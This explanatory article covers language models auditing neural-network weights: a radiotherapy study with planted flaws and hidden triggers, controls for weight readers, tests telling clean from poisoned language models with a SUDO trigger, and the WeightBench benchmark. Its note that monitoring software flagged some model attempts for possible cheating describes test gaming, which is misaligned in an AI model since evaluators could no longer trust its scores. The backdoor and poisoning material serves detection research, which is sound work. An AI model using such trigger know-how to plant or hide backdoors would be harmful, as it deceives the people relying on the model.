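The main networks have two hidden layers of 16 units each and one output, and a score above zero means escalate. The first layer has 8 × 16 weights and 16 biases, the second has 16 × 16 weights and 16 biases, and the output has 16 weights and 1 bias, for a total of 433 parameters. Nusrat and Nusrat also trained a few networks with 1,377 and 4,801 parameters.

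### Eighteen flawed networks and five sound ones

Nusrat and Nusrat planted the flaws through the training data, as a careless or malicious developer might. They trained 18 flawed networks, three for each of six flaws, and three networks without a flaw.

Four of the flaws each silenced one rule through the kind of shared shortcut described earlier for the jawbone rule. In the training data for a silenced cord rule, for example, every request that broke the cord rule also had a missing structure. The fifth flaw was an outdated threshold, under which the network escalated only if the cord limit was more than 3 gray too low. The sixth was a hidden trigger, for which the training data labelled requests with a missing structure as passes if the tumour region measured between 212 and 216 cubic centimetres.

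The three networks without a planted flaw made 3, 1 and 0 errors on 416,809 test requests. Two more from an earlier pilot made 7 and 5, so the study had five sound networks.

The auditor was Claude Opus 5.5, a language model from Anthropic. It received the protocol, the table of inputs, the architecture and every weight to four decimal places. It had no data and no tools, so it couldn't run the network and had to do any calculation in its own text. Opus 5.5 had to say whether the network followed the protocol for every request in range. If the network didn't, Opus 5.5 had to describe where it failed and return the smallest change to the weights that would fix it.

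Each audit was limited to two replies of about 128,000 tokens or 45 minutes. In the main series, if an audit had produced no answer by then, Nusrat and Nusrat sent a message asking for an immediate final verdict. They reported these verdicts separately as forced.

Nusrat and Nusrat also tested every claim Opus 5.5 made. A flawed network counted as detected only if Opus 5.5 classified it as deviating from the protocol and described regions that, once confirmed by tests, covered at least half of the failures the planted flaw caused. They fixed these rules before reading any of the answers in the main series.

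### What the language model found

Opus 5.5 identified the broken rule in 16 of the 18 flawed networks, with a 95% confidence interval of 67% to 97%.

| Planted flaw | Affected requests the network got wrong | Networks detected | Weights changed to repair it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hot-spot rule silenced | 98% to nearly 100% | 3 of 3 | 3, 3 and 39 |
| Jawbone rule silenced | 100% | 3 of 3 | 21, 24 and 53 |
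| Cord rule silenced | Nearly 100% | 3 of 3 | 5, 4 and 3 |
| Missing-structure rule silenced | 54% to 68% | 3 of 3 | 1, 1 and 1 |
| Cord threshold shifted by 3 gray | Nearly 100% | 3 of 3 | 3, 1 and 2 |
| Hidden trigger | 58% to 96% | 1 of 3 | 1 |

The shifted threshold shows what reading weights can involve. The network sees each dose as (gray − 50)/10. Suppose one hidden unit multiplies the lowest achievable cord dose by w and the cord limit by −w, and ignores the other inputs. If d is the number of gray by which the limit is too low, the two 50s cancel and the unit computes

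h = max(0, w·d/10 + b)

The unit switches on when d is greater than −10·b/w, which is 2.6 gray for w = 2 and a bias b of −0.52. A network that follows the protocol should react as soon as d is above zero, so this one misses every request between 0 and 2.6 gray. Opus 5.5 calculated this threshold for each cord unit. In the three networks with the shifted threshold, the earliest cord unit switched on at 2.5 to 2.7 gray. In every other network with a cord unit, the earliest switched on at 0.03 gray or less.

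A silenced rule affects the weights differently. If training never requires the network to use an input, the 16 weights on that input tend to stay small, and they all appear in one column of the list.

Opus 5.5 could have guessed the flaws from the protocol alone, since the jawbone rule is the only one with two conditions and looks the easiest to get wrong. Nusrat and Nusrat asked it three times to judge a network without seeing the weights. Each time it ranked the jawbone rule as the most likely failure, but it predicted that the network would escalate too often, whereas the planted flaw made networks escalate too rarely. With the weights, it got the direction right. It also named the correct rule in all nine networks where one of the other three rules was silent, while guessing the same rule each time would have been right for at most three.

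Hidden triggers were much harder. Opus 5.5 found the one in the second network. When forced to give a verdict on the first, it blamed the jawbone rule, which was working. Its edit left the trigger in place and made 1,181 correct decisions wrong, all on requests the network should have escalated. It declared the third network correct. The first network's trigger also wasn't quite the one Nusrat and Nusrat had intended. The network failed on 99% of the affected requests when there was no jawbone inside the tumour region and on 2% when there was some, so anyone looking for a simple volume rule would have had trouble seeing it.

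An auditor can also find one flaw and miss another. Four pilot networks with a silenced jawbone rule had a second flaw that nobody had planted. They passed about a quarter of the requests whose only problem was a missing structure. Opus 5.5 found and repaired the jawbone rule in all four networks but never mentioned the second flaw.

### Clearing a sound network

Opus 5.5 cleared two of the five sound networks without a forced verdict. One audit took 16 minutes and about 115,000 tokens. The other took 38 minutes and about 275,000 tokens. It could exceed the study's usual limit because Anthropic's safety filter had interrupted it, and the interruption didn't count towards the limit.

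When forced to give a verdict on a third network, Opus 5.5 judged it correct but called this "a tentative reading of the weights, not a checked result." Its forced verdict on a fourth was a false alarm, and the edit made 2,018 correct decisions wrong. It reached no verdict in two attempts on the fifth.

The two-out-of-five result comes from a small sample, and its 95% interval is roughly 12% to 77%. The conditions also made the task harder, as the safety filter interrupted five of the eight audits of sound networks, compared with one of the 23 audits of networks with a silenced rule or a shifted threshold. Extra time alone doesn't seem to solve the problem. When Nusrat and Nusrat ran seven audits at the highest reasoning setting, none had produced an answer after 66 minutes and about 480,000 tokens.

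It makes sense that clearing a network takes longer. A reader can show that a network is flawed by finding one unit that switches on in the wrong place, but showing that it is sound requires ruling out a mistake anywhere in the range of the eight inputs. With 32 hidden units, there are up to 2³², or about four billion, on-off cases. A formal verifier can keep track of them, but doing so in running text is very hard.

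For an auditor, failing to clear sound networks is a bigger problem than missing a few flaws. A hospital commissions an audit mainly to find out whether it can use a network. A tool that called every network flawed would never miss a flaw, but it wouldn't help the hospital decide. Suppose 20 networks are waiting for approval and two are flawed. At the rates in this study, Opus 5.5 would probably find both flaws and clear about seven of the 18 sound networks. Physicists would have to examine the other 11 in some other way.

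They would have to examine the seven as well. Opus 5.5 declared four networks correct in these audits, counting the forced verdict, and one of the four had the undetected trigger. A reported flaw comes with a description of the requests that should fail, so the auditor can run some of them, but a verdict of correct comes with nothing comparable to test.

Using such tests, Nusrat and Nusrat confirmed 32 of the 38 failure regions claimed across the weight-reading audits, including those by other language models. Three of the remaining claims were partly right and three were false. All three false claims came with a warning that the answer was unfinished, so an auditor could reasonably discard any verdict that the language model gives only because it has run out of time.

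### Repairs that change three weights

Opus 5.5 removed all 16 of the flaws it detected, and the networks then made no errors on the affected test requests. It changed a median of three weights. Fourteen of the repairs introduced no new errors in the test set. The other two, both for the shifted cord threshold, sent 2 and 18 extra requests to a physicist, which wastes time but doesn't endanger anyone.

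Repairing the shifted threshold means changing the biases of one to three units. In the example above, replacing the bias of −0.52 with zero makes the unit switch on at zero gray instead of 2.6. A silenced jawbone rule needs a new check, which Opus 5.5 typically built from hidden units that had hardly ever been active. One way to build such a check is

u₁ = max(0, 0.1 − forced volume)

u₂ = max(0, jawbone limit − coverage dose)

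g = max(0, 1 − K·u₁ − K·u₂)

If both conditions of the rule hold, u₁ and u₂ are zero and g is 1. If either clearly fails, a large K pushes g down to zero. The output adds g with a weight large enough to outweigh every other unit.

The usual way to repair a network is fine-tuning. Nusrat and Nusrat fine-tuned each flawed network on 200,000 requests with the correct answers, using the same training schedule as before. This took about three seconds per network. Fine-tuning repaired all 18 networks, including the three with triggers, but it introduced a median of three new errors per network (114 at most) and changed at least 432 of each network's 433 weights.

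Fine-tuning was faster and fixed more flaws. The advantage of the small repair is that a physicist can look at three changed numbers and work out what they do, while the rest of the network stays as the hospital approved it. It is less clear how much this advantage matters, because Nusrat and Nusrat say the hospital would have to test and approve the network again after either kind of repair.

The repairs also depended on a correct diagnosis. Random changes of the same number and size left the networks wrong on about half of the affected requests and damaged their other decisions. A language model isn't essential once the broken rule is known. A short script that wrote a standard check for that rule repaired all 18 networks, but it also made correct decisions wrong in six of them, including 5,074 decisions in one network.

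### When a repair fails in 16-bit arithmetic

Some of the new checks contained weights as large as 20 million. These worked in the arithmetic the study normally used, but many operators run networks with 16-bit numbers. A common 16-bit format can only store values up to 65,504, and the computer replaces anything larger with infinity.

The failure then happens in three steps:

1. A weight of 100,000 becomes infinity.
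2. The network multiplies it by a unit that is switched off, or subtracts one infinity from another. Neither calculation has an answer, so the computer records the result as "not a number", and the final score becomes "not a number" too.
3. The software checks whether the score is above zero. Any such comparison with "not a number" comes out false, so the request goes to automated planning.

Every repair with weights of 100,000 or more failed in 16-bit arithmetic, including two of the three jawbone repairs in the main series. In nearly all of these cases, the network sent every request to automated planning, so it was right on only the 24.8% of test requests that belonged there and missed every request that a physicist needed to see. A repair to the hot-spot rule with weights of 50,000 partly failed, and almost all of its errors were also failures to send a request to a physicist.

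The danger comes partly from how the decision rule is written. If the software sent a request to automated planning only when the score was below zero, the same overflow would send every request to a physicist. The clinic would notice within hours, and no patient would be at risk. An auditor should therefore test a repaired network in the arithmetic it will use when deployed and find out what the surrounding software does with an undefined score.

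### Cheaper ways to find the same flaws

Nusrat and Nusrat compared weight reading with three simpler methods.

| Method | Silenced or shifted rules found | Triggers found | Sound networks cleared | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5.5 reads the weights | 15 of 15 | 1 of 3 | 2 of 5, and 1 forced | Minutes to tens of minutes per network |
| Opus 5.5 sends up to 150 test requests | 5 of 5 | 1 of 3 | 1 of 1 | 2 to 3 minutes per network |
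| A statistic chosen for the flaw | 15 of 15 | 0 of 3 | Not applicable | Almost none |
| Full run against the protocol | 15 of 15 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 0.4 seconds for all 21 networks |

In the second method, Opus 5.5 had only black-box access: it designed up to three sets of 50 requests and saw the network's score for each. For every silenced or shifted rule, this worked as well as reading the weights, though Nusrat and Nusrat tried it on only one network per flaw. Opus 5.5 also found one trigger, in a different network from the one where it had found a trigger by reading the weights. The volume range it gave for this trigger was 4.5 times too wide, and the answer counted as a detection only because the scoring used many test requests from inside the trigger's actual range.

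The statistics need no language model. One measures how strongly the first layer responds to each input j:

√(w₁ⱼ² + w₂ⱼ² + … + w₁₆ⱼ²)

The rule whose own inputs have the smallest weights is probably the silent one. Picking that rule gave the right answer in all 12 networks with a silenced rule, but in none of the three with a shifted threshold. The switch-on point identified those three. Neither statistic could replace an audit, because Nusrat and Nusrat chose each one knowing what kind of flaw to look for. The first would also flag a rule in a sound network, since some input always has the smallest weights. Opus 5.5's main contribution to detection was choosing a suitable calculation without knowing the type of flaw.

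The full run is the earlier comparison with the coded rules, on 399,528 requests. It clearly separates the flawed networks from the sound ones. The sound networks made at most three errors, while those with a silenced or shifted rule made at least 10,523. The networks with triggers made 354 to 473 errors, even though the set left out requests inside the trigger's volume range.

The full run is possible only because the protocol fits into a few lines of code, and anyone with that code could use it instead of a network to screen the requests. Nusrat and Nusrat say that their networks stand in for models whose intended behaviour nobody can write down so simply. The full run isn't possible for such models, but the study doesn't show that a language model could audit them either, because Opus 5.5 also received an exact protocol.

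Results with other language models were mixed. Claude Sonnet 5.5 found and repaired all three flaws it was given. The smaller Haiku 5.5 reported a flaw in a sound network, and the older Opus 4.6 reached no verdict on any of its four networks. Claude Fable 5.1 began one audit by making 840 calls to a code tool that didn't exist. Some of these models were limited to replies half as long as Opus 5.5's, so the comparison doesn't show which model reads weights best.

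All of this evidence is new and comes from very small networks. The MIT report is a blog post. The radiotherapy study is a preprint by two researchers, who ran all their audits on the day the MIT post appeared and audited most networks once. Audits of the networks with 4,801 weights took 4.5 to 7 minutes, less than audits of the smallest networks, but these larger networks had only the silenced jawbone rule, which the simple statistic could also detect.

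Each weight in a network takes about ten characters to print. A network with 433 weights fits on a couple of pages, but a language model with 70 billion weights would need 700 billion characters, far more than any language model can read at once, so an auditing model would need code to process them. *WeightBench* (Marasini, Khadka and Rahimi, 2026) tested language models on 42 tasks with networks of up to 7 billion weights. The best models could read small networks, but they couldn't yet repair language models or recognise when a requested repair was impossible.

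## Checking that a weight reader is not guessing

A weight reader can give the right answer without using the weights if the prompt reveals it. For example, if the prompt says that a network takes small colour pictures and has ten outputs, CIFAR-10 is a good guess because it is a very common image dataset of that shape. A reader may also use the weights but rely on a statistic, such as their average size, that predicts the right answer only in the test networks.

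Seven controls help to separate these cases. For each one, the auditor should decide beforehand which result would count as a failure.

| Control | What the auditor does | What a reliable reader does |
|---|---|---|
| No weights | Sends the same prompt without the numbers | Does no better than chance |
| Meaningless weights | Shuffles the numbers in each layer, or sends an untrained network | Reports that there is nothing to read |
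| Relabelled outputs | Renumbers the classes | Follows the new numbering |
| Same function, different weights | Reorders or rescales the hidden units | Gives the same answer |
| Different function, same statistics | Swaps weights in the last layer | Gives the new function's answer |
| Simple statistic | Calculates an obvious summary of the weights | Finds something the summary doesn't show |
| Running the network | Tests each claim on real inputs | Makes claims that pass |

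### Removing or shuffling the weights

In *Function-Preserving Audits of Visual Weight Readers*, Cha, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested language models on 60 small networks that each store one shape: a circle, square, diamond, triangle, cross or ring. Each network takes a position, and its output shows whether that position lies inside the shape. Given the network's 129 weights, GPT-6 Astra named the correct shape for 52 of the 60 networks. The team then deleted the weights and kept the rest of the prompt, including the definitions of the six shapes. Astra got 10 right, the number expected from guessing, so the rest of the prompt had not revealed the answer.

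Qwen3.5-27B, an open model that had to answer without first reasoning in text, got 7 right with the weights and 9 without them. It got all 60 right when the prompt named the shape instead of giving the weights, so the question itself was not too hard for it.

Goworek and colleagues at the Alan Turing Institute repeated some of the MIT experiments in a three-day sprint. They showed Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 each of the four game-playing networks three times, and each model named the correct game in all 12 readings. For networks that draw shapes, Astra was right in 9 of 9 readings and Opus 5.5 in 8 of 9. When the team shuffled the numbers within each weight matrix, both models' accuracy fell to chance. Shuffling keeps each matrix's average, spread and largest value, so the models must have used the positions of the weights.

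The same control showed that DeepSeek-V4-Pro was a weaker reader. It named the right game or shape in 11 of 28 readings, but it also got 4 of 14 right on shuffled weights, so the 11 correct readings are weak evidence that it can read weights. For the shuffled game networks, it answered Pac-Man 7 times out of 8, with a median confidence of 80%.

*Same Fix, Different Weights* (Kundu, 2026) used untrained networks instead. Opus 5.5 recognised all ten as untrained. Auditors need cases like these to see whether the reader ever reports finding nothing.

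### Relabelling the outputs of an image classifier

Ahmed trained image classifiers of about 125,000 weights each on five image datasets, then gave Opus 5.5 all the weights of one network at a time as text and asked which dataset the network was trained on. The prompt contained the architecture but no dataset or class names, and Opus 5.5 had no tools. The table shows its answers.

| What the network learned from | Network's accuracy | Answer | Confidence |
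|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (two networks) | 82% | CIFAR-10 | 90% and 92% |
| CIFAR-10, with outputs renumbered | 82% | CIFAR-10 | 72% |
| CIFAR-10, with weights shuffled afterwards | 8% | CIFAR-10 | 45% |
| Fast-food photographs (three networks) | 53% to 58% | CIFAR-10 | 45%, 50% and 60% |
| Handwritten Japanese characters (two networks) | 98% | MNIST, a set of handwritten digits | 80% and 85% |
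| Photographs of cats and dogs (two networks) | 88% | CIFAKE, a set for detecting AI-generated images, and Cats vs Dogs | 30% and 35% |

The correct answers on CIFAR-10 were based on evidence in the weights. In the last layer, many hidden units push outputs 0, 1, 8 and 9 in one direction and the other six in the opposite direction. In CIFAR-10's standard numbering, the first group is the vehicles and the second is the animals. When Ahmed asked in a separate prompt what each output meant, Opus 5.5 named all ten correctly.

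Ahmed then moved the vehicles to outputs 2, 4, 5 and 7, which didn't change what the network could recognise or how accurate it was. Opus 5.5 found the new group at 2, 4, 5 and 7, but still concluded that the outputs followed the standard order. It interpreted nine pairs of classes and got them all wrong, for example taking the outputs for automobile and truck to be deer and horse. It had found the groups in the weights but supplied the class names from memory. A reader that traced wheels or fur from the pixels to the outputs wouldn't have needed the numbering.

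On the shuffled network, Opus 5.5 correctly reported that the two groups were missing, and it disclosed that its guess relied partly on how common CIFAR-10 is. But it didn't report that the weights were scrambled. The answer still passed under Ahmed's rules because its confidence was below 50%, though an auditor might want a stricter rule.

Opus 5.5 was much better at arithmetic. Ahmed stopped one network after three training updates, and Opus 5.5 inferred that there had been about three. Networks of this design keep a running average of how much their activations vary. The average starts at 1, and by default each update keeps 90% of the old value, so values near 0.9³ = 0.729 suggest three updates. An auditor could use this kind of reasoning to check a developer's account of a training run.

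For a network that classifies satellite pictures with 99.57% accuracy, Opus 5.5 answered "animal photos" with 70% confidence. It correctly found that a feature for the colour green favours output 4, but it labelled that output "frog", a CIFAR-10 class, when the output means trees.

Ahmed ran most conditions once, and no second person checked the scoring. Opus 5.5 had no calculator, and following 125,000 weights by hand in one reply may be impossible for any reader.

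Kundu found a similar pattern in repeated attempts. Opus 5.5 examined three small language models trained on Python code, English and Japanese in Roman letters. It answered "English" in all 15 readings. In each reading it also identified the attention heads that copy earlier text, which Kundu had confirmed by measurement. For networks that controlled simple simulated machines, it named the standard benchmark with the same number of inputs and outputs in 47 of 56 readings.

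### Changing the weights but not the function

Cha and colleagues reordered each network's hidden units at random and rescaled them by factors between 1/16 and 16, which leaves the outputs the same. They then compared how often each reader named the right shape. Random guessing would be right 16.7% of the time.

| Reader | Original weights | Reordered and rescaled |
|---|---|---|
| 28 summary statistics | 96.7% | 24.2% |
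| A trained network that ignores the order of the units | 96.7% | 20.0% |
| The same kind of network, with each unit's scale normalised | 95.0% | 95.0% |
| The stored network's outputs at 81 positions | 100% | 100% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 88.3% | 81.1% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 86.7% | 79.4% |

The summary statistics did well on the original weights because training tends to produce weights of typical sizes for each shape. But a shape doesn't require weights of those sizes, and the reader failed when the sizes changed. Normalising fixes this by dividing each unit's incoming weights and bias by their combined length and multiplying its outgoing weight by the same number. In the distance network, h1 has incoming weights and bias (1, −1, 0) and outgoing weight 1. Doubling the incoming values and halving the outgoing weight gives (2, −2, 0) and 0.5. Both versions normalise to (0.71, −0.71, 0) and 1.41.

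The two language models each lost about seven percentage points of accuracy, but their answers also vary between attempts. Astra gave different answers in 13.3% of pairs when both readings used the same weights, and in 15.7% when one used the original weights and the other the changed ones. An auditor who asked only once about each version would have blamed the new weights for disagreements that mostly occur even when the weights stay the same. Cha and colleagues asked three times about each version, but a test of whether the overall pattern of answers had changed was still inconclusive (p = 0.162). The drop in accuracy is better supported, with a 95% interval for Astra of 2.2 to 12.8 points.

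A reader's answers can also change while its accuracy stays almost the same. Cha and colleagues tested HiddenProbe, a reader that uses a network's activations, on networks that store 10,000 photographs. These networks use sine waves instead of max(0, …), so adding a full period to a unit's input has no effect on its output. Such shifts lowered HiddenProbe's accuracy only from 57.8% to 57.6%, but changed 7.3% of its answers, because nearly as many wrong answers became right as right ones became wrong. Auditors should therefore count changed answers as well as measure accuracy.

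### Changing the function but not the statistics

A reader can pass that control by relying on a statistic that reordering and rescaling don't change. In *When Can a Rewiring Control Test LLM Weight Readers?*, Kumar and Najan (2026) propose the opposite change, which alters what the network computes but keeps the summary statistics of each layer the same. For example, the flawed distance network computes y = h1 + h2 + 100·h3. Swapping the output weights of h1 and h3 makes it compute y = 100·h1 + h2 + h3, and the output for the inputs 0.9 and 0.4 rises from 0.5 to 50. A reader that uses only the summary statistics must give the same answer for both networks.

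Kumar and Najan made such swaps in 24 networks of 67 weights each. They gave the reader the weights and an input, and it had to predict which of three classes the network would output. A model that they requested as GPT-6.1 Sol was right every time on the original, reordered and rewired networks. Without the weights, it was right 29.2% of the time.

They don't count this as proof that the model avoided shortcuts, because no simple statistic could predict these networks' answers, so there was no working shortcut for the control to rule out. They also couldn't confirm which model the service had used.

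So Kumar and Najan built networks with a shortcut, a simple rule that uses only what the swap leaves unchanged and gives the right class for 94.8% of inputs. On the original weights, a model using this rule is hard to tell from one doing the full calculation. On inputs whose class changed after the swap, the rule gave the new class only 5.7% of the time. Qwen3.8-27B, which they ran on their own computers, gave the new class for 90.6% of those inputs and the old class for 1.0%, so it had almost certainly done the calculation. They confirmed the result on 24 new networks. They found no evidence that the model used the weights when its step-by-step reasoning was switched off.

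This is the best evidence so far that a general-purpose language model can calculate with raw weights. But the networks were tiny, and the task was to work out one output for one input, while an auditor needs to know what a network does across all its inputs.

### Comparing the reader with a simple picture

Goworek and colleagues compared Astra's readings of the game-playing networks with a heat map. For each square of the board and each kind of object, the map shows the combined size of the 32 weights from the matching input. If an object never appears on a square during training, those weights keep their small starting values. The map therefore shows where objects appeared, and a person can easily see the paddle's row in Breakout or the maze in Pac-Man.

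The team then trained networks on three games that weren't in the MIT study, including two they had designed themselves. Astra read each network three times.

| Game | What Astra recovered | What it missed |
|---|---|---|
| An asteroid falls towards a spaceship and dodges its bullets | A target on the bottom row, with moving hazards on the way down | The ship fires the hazards; Astra called the game Frogger all three times |
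| Whac-A-Mole, where the player hits a mole by choosing the "do nothing" action | Nine holes, some of them dangerous, and the game's name | How the player hits a mole |
| A player on the middle row shoots up and down at targets | The row and the targets; in one reading, that up and down fire shots | A missed shot comes back from the other side of the board |

Astra read the layout rather than guessing it. An earlier, less-trained Whac-A-Mole network used only six of the nine holes, and Astra found exactly those six. But the heat map also shows the layout. Apart from the one reading that worked out the shooting, Astra mostly missed the rules that the map doesn't show, such as what each action does. An auditor cares more about those rules. A similar map of a lending model would show that income matters, but not whether a higher income raises or lowers the score.

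A simple statistic can match the language model, as in the radiotherapy study, or beat it. On the original weights in Cha and colleagues' study, a reader using 28 summary statistics identified more shapes correctly than Astra did, though it was trained on 300 labelled networks and Astra had no labelled examples.

### Testing the reader's claims on the network

A reader can quote the weights correctly and still misinterpret them, so checking the quotes isn't enough. In the sessions for which Ahmed kept a tally, scripts compared 164 quoted values, or small groups of values, with the real weights and found only two errors. The interpretations were far less reliable. In one session, the reader examined 10 of a network's 78 hidden units, reported that the evidence for cats and dogs was strongest in the top row of the picture, and took this as a sign of heads and ears. Across all 78 units, the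 evidence was strongest in the second row. In the satellite network, a feature that Opus 5.5 called "blue" responded less to bluer pictures. Running the network on some pictures revealed this error, which nobody could have found by rereading the quoted numbers.

A weight reader's claims are easiest to test if they are stated as a program. Goworek and colleagues asked Opus 5.5 and Astra to translate into Python the Breakout network that Astra had written. Both could analyse the weights with code but were told not to run the network. Each program's moves matched the network's in all 49,189 game states that the team compared.

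An auditor would welcome a translation like that, but this network was unusually easy to translate because Astra had left most of its weights at zero. Training gives nearly all of a network's weights nonzero values, and Goworek and colleagues didn't report translating a trained network.

### Choosing between a clean and a poisoned language model

In a test closer to an audit, Goworek and colleagues trained small language models of 190 million weights, some of them on poisoned text that taught them to produce gibberish whenever a prompt contained the word SUDO in angle brackets. Astra received the weights of one clean and one poisoned model as text files and had to say which was poisoned. It could read and write files but couldn't run code. In other tests it compared a malicious adapter for a larger model with a harmless one. Guessing would be right half the time in both kinds of test.

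| What Astra had to pick out | Correct |
|---|---|
| A model poisoned throughout its training | 10 of 10 |
| A model poisoned by extra training at the end | 7 of 10 |
| An adapter that makes the model lie or run a scam | 23 of 32 |
| An adapter with a hidden trigger | 13 of 32 and 17 of 32, at two reasoning settings |

Guessing would get ten out of ten right about once in a thousand tries, but seven or more out of ten about one time in six. The chance of guessing 23 or more out of 32 correctly is about 1%. That figure treats the 32 readings as independent, but the team had only two malicious and two harmless adapters, so Astra judged the same few pairs repeatedly. On adapters with hidden triggers, Astra did no better than guessing.

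Astra never found the trigger word or described what the poisoned models did. In the ten successful readings, it pointed to a few special tokens that ordinary text rarely contains and took them for the trigger. Training had changed their entries in the poisoned model, while those in the clean model still looked random. Goworek and colleagues think these traces came from the gibberish, not the trigger, because the gibberish used the whole vocabulary, including the special tokens. If so, an attack that makes a model write ordinary sentences might leave no such trace. For the model poisoned at the end, Astra mostly concluded, wrongly, that someone had trained it to stop writing early.

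The two models in the easy test had also been trained separately from the start, so they differed in many ways besides the poison. A useful extra control would be to test Astra on a pair of separately trained clean models. This would show how often Astra flags a clean model as poisoned, which these tests can't measure because the prompt always stated that one of the two was poisoned. An auditor usually has only one model, has no clean copy to compare it with, and doesn't know whether anything is wrong.

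Kundu's results are more encouraging for one kind of fault. Opus 5.5 identified the language model trained to agree with its user in all 6 readings, which Astra had failed to do in the MIT study. The set-ups differed, however, because Kundu trained new models and supplied their vocabulary.

### How language models score on WeightBench

WeightBench (Marasini et al.) builds some of these controls into the test. Software monitors each language model's calculations to stop it from running or training the network it is examining. The benchmark also reorders and rotates the networks' weights without changing what they compute, so a language model can't succeed by remembering where a known fault is in a public model.

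Scores run from 0 to 1. For repairs, the score starts with the improvement achieved and falls if the repair damages other abilities. A 10% drop on other tests reduces the score by a fifth.

| Task | Opus 5.5 | Sonnet 5.5 | Haiku 5.5 | DeepSeek v4-flash | GPT-6.1 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read weights (10 tasks) | 0.74 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.47 | 0.93 |
| Repair a network (13) | 0.40 | 0.38 | 0.30 | 0.19 | 0.57 (9 tasks) |
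| Recognise an impossible repair (5) | 0.49 | 0.50 | 0.49 | 0.18 | 0.26 |
| Write a network (6) | 0.83 | 0.57 | 0.37 | 0.00 | 0.86 |
| Compress a network (8) | 0.21 | 0.23 | 0.18 | 0.24 | 0.22 |

The scores for impossible repairs should worry an auditor most. Some of the requested edits would require knowledge that the network never learned, so the language model should refuse them. The three Claude models scored about 0.5, which Marasini and colleagues describe as essentially random guessing. GPT-6.1 Sol, the best reader, scored even lower. A language model that can't tell when a repair is impossible may give the auditor a useless edit.

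All these scores are lower bounds. Attempts that the monitoring software flagged for possible cheating scored zero pending human review, and none had been reviewed yet. This affected 11 of Opus 5.5's 77 attempts and 7 of GPT-6.1 Sol's 38. The models also had only one or two attempts at each task. For half the tasks, the solution that proves the task possible used information the language models didn't have, so a low score on those tasks may be weak evidence about their skill.

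### A shallow ability or a well-informed guess

Goworek and colleagues conclude that language models can really read small networks, but not deeply. The ability is recent. Opus 4.5, from late 2025, answered "Freeway" for 19 of 20 game networks, while Opus 5, from July 2026, got 28 of 29 readings right. Ahmed describes the same ability less generously, as arithmetic on the outer layers, with the rest filled in from familiarity with public datasets. On that view, newer models might only become better at recognising well-known networks.

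The controls rule out pure guessing. Answers fell to chance when researchers removed or shuffled the weights, and when they rewired tiny networks, the answers matched the new function. Ahmed's account fits the larger networks better. In one session, Opus 5.5 reported that it had traced only 7 of the 77 channels in a middle layer.

If the amount of calculation is the only obstacle, more computing time or permission to run code should remove it. On Kumar and Najan's networks, the answers stayed correct as the number of weights grew from 67 to 4,099, and the length of the model's output grew more slowly than the network. But being able to run code doesn't stop a model from relying on familiar answers. In Kundu's study, Opus 5.5 answered "English" 15 times even though it could analyse the weights with Python.

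Familiarity matters less in many audits than in these experiments, because the auditor knows what the inputs and outputs mean and can explain them in the prompt, as Nusrat and Nusrat did for the radiotherapy networks. The reader then doesn't have to guess whether output 4 is a tree or a frog. But it can still guess the flaw from the written requirement, so the control without weights remains necessary.

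These results also go out of date quickly. Opus 5.5 failed a control in November 2026, but neither a failure nor a pass shows how a model's successor will do, so auditors should repeat the controls for each new model and each new kind of network. The cost is manageable. Kundu's ten experiments took 193 runs and cost $83.38 in model usage fees, controls included.

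## Editing a network so that it meets the requirement

If a network fails an audit, the developer can withdraw it, retrain it, fine-tune it, adjust its outputs or edit its weights. Which of these options are possible depends largely on who still has the training data and who can see the weights.

### What each repair needs

Retraining gives the developer the most freedom. They can rebalance the training data or add a penalty for unfairness to the training loss. But retraining takes as long as training the original model did, and it requires the original training data. Ma, Xuan and colleagues (2026) point out in *Provable Fairness Repair for Deep Neural Networks* that a company that got its model from someone else may not have that data.

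Fine-tuning is quicker than retraining from scratch because it starts from the existing weights. It still needs the correct outputs for the inputs the model gets wrong, and according to *Repairing Neural Networks for Safety in Robotic Systems using Predictive Models* (2024), getting them may require collecting more data.

Adjusting the outputs doesn't change the model itself. The lending model from an earlier section approved 80% of qualified applicants in group A and 65% in group B. If it approves everyone who scores above 600, the lender could lower the cut-off to 580 for group B only. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) notes that this suits proprietary models already in use, because it doesn't require the weights. But to use such methods, the lender must usually know each new applicant's group when making the decision, according to *Fairness in Recommendation*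 (2022). A lender may not have that information, and in some places the law forbids lenders to use it.

Editing the weights requires white-box access, but the edited model takes the same inputs as before.

Researchers disagree about which repair best balances fairness and accuracy. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* favours adding a fairness penalty during training. Cruz and Hardt (2023), in *Unprocessing Seven Years of Algorithmic Fairness*, ran thousands of model evaluations on tabular data and found that adjusting the outputs of the most accurate model matched or beat every other method they tested. They explain that earlier comparisons often started from different models or enforced fairness to different degrees. A developer who has an accurate model and knows each applicant's group therefore has little reason to try a more complicated method. Weight editing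 makes more sense when the group is unknown, or when the requirement concerns the network's structure, such as how many inputs it uses.

The times in the table come from experiments on small networks, except for retraining.

| Repair | Data | Time | Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrain | The full training data | As long as the original training | The developer's training set-up |
| Fine-tune | Cases with correct answers | About 1 second | Weights |
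| Adjust outputs | Cases with known groups, and usually the group of each new person | 0.1 to 4 seconds | Outputs |
| Edit weights with a proof (Ma and colleagues) | 100 cases to repair and up to 500 training examples | 18 seconds | Weights and architecture |
| Edit weights with a metanetwork (Kalogeropoulos and colleagues) | Thousands of networks and a sample of cases, once | 0.03 seconds, after training the metanetwork | Weights and architecture |

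### How far an edit drifts from the original

In their December 2025 paper, Kalogeropoulos and colleagues use the same formula for every requirement. They look for the edited network with the lowest value of

d + λ·r

The function r measures how far the network is from meeting the requirement, and d measures how much the edited network's outputs differ from the original's. The coefficient λ (lambda) sets how much weight r gets.

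For classifiers they calculate d with the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which compares two sets of probabilities. If P is the original network's probabilities for one case, Q is the edited network's, and M = (P + Q)/2 is their average, then

JSD(P, Q) = ½·Σ Pₖ·log₂(Pₖ/Mₖ) + ½·Σ Qₖ·log₂(Qₖ/Mₖ)

where the sums run over the possible answers k. With logarithms to base 2, the result lies between 0 and 1. Averaging it over many cases gives d. For one loan applicant, it works out like this:

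| Original network | Edited network | Divergence |
|---|---|---|
| 90% approve | 90% approve | 0 |
| 90% approve | 70% approve | 0.047 |
| 90% approve | 100% approve | 0.052 |
| 90% approve | 10% approve | 0.531 |

The formula for d does not use the correct answers, so an edit that corrects a mistake, such as a wrongful rejection, adds as much to d as an edit that introduces an equally large mistake. This makes d a sensible measure only when the original model mostly works.

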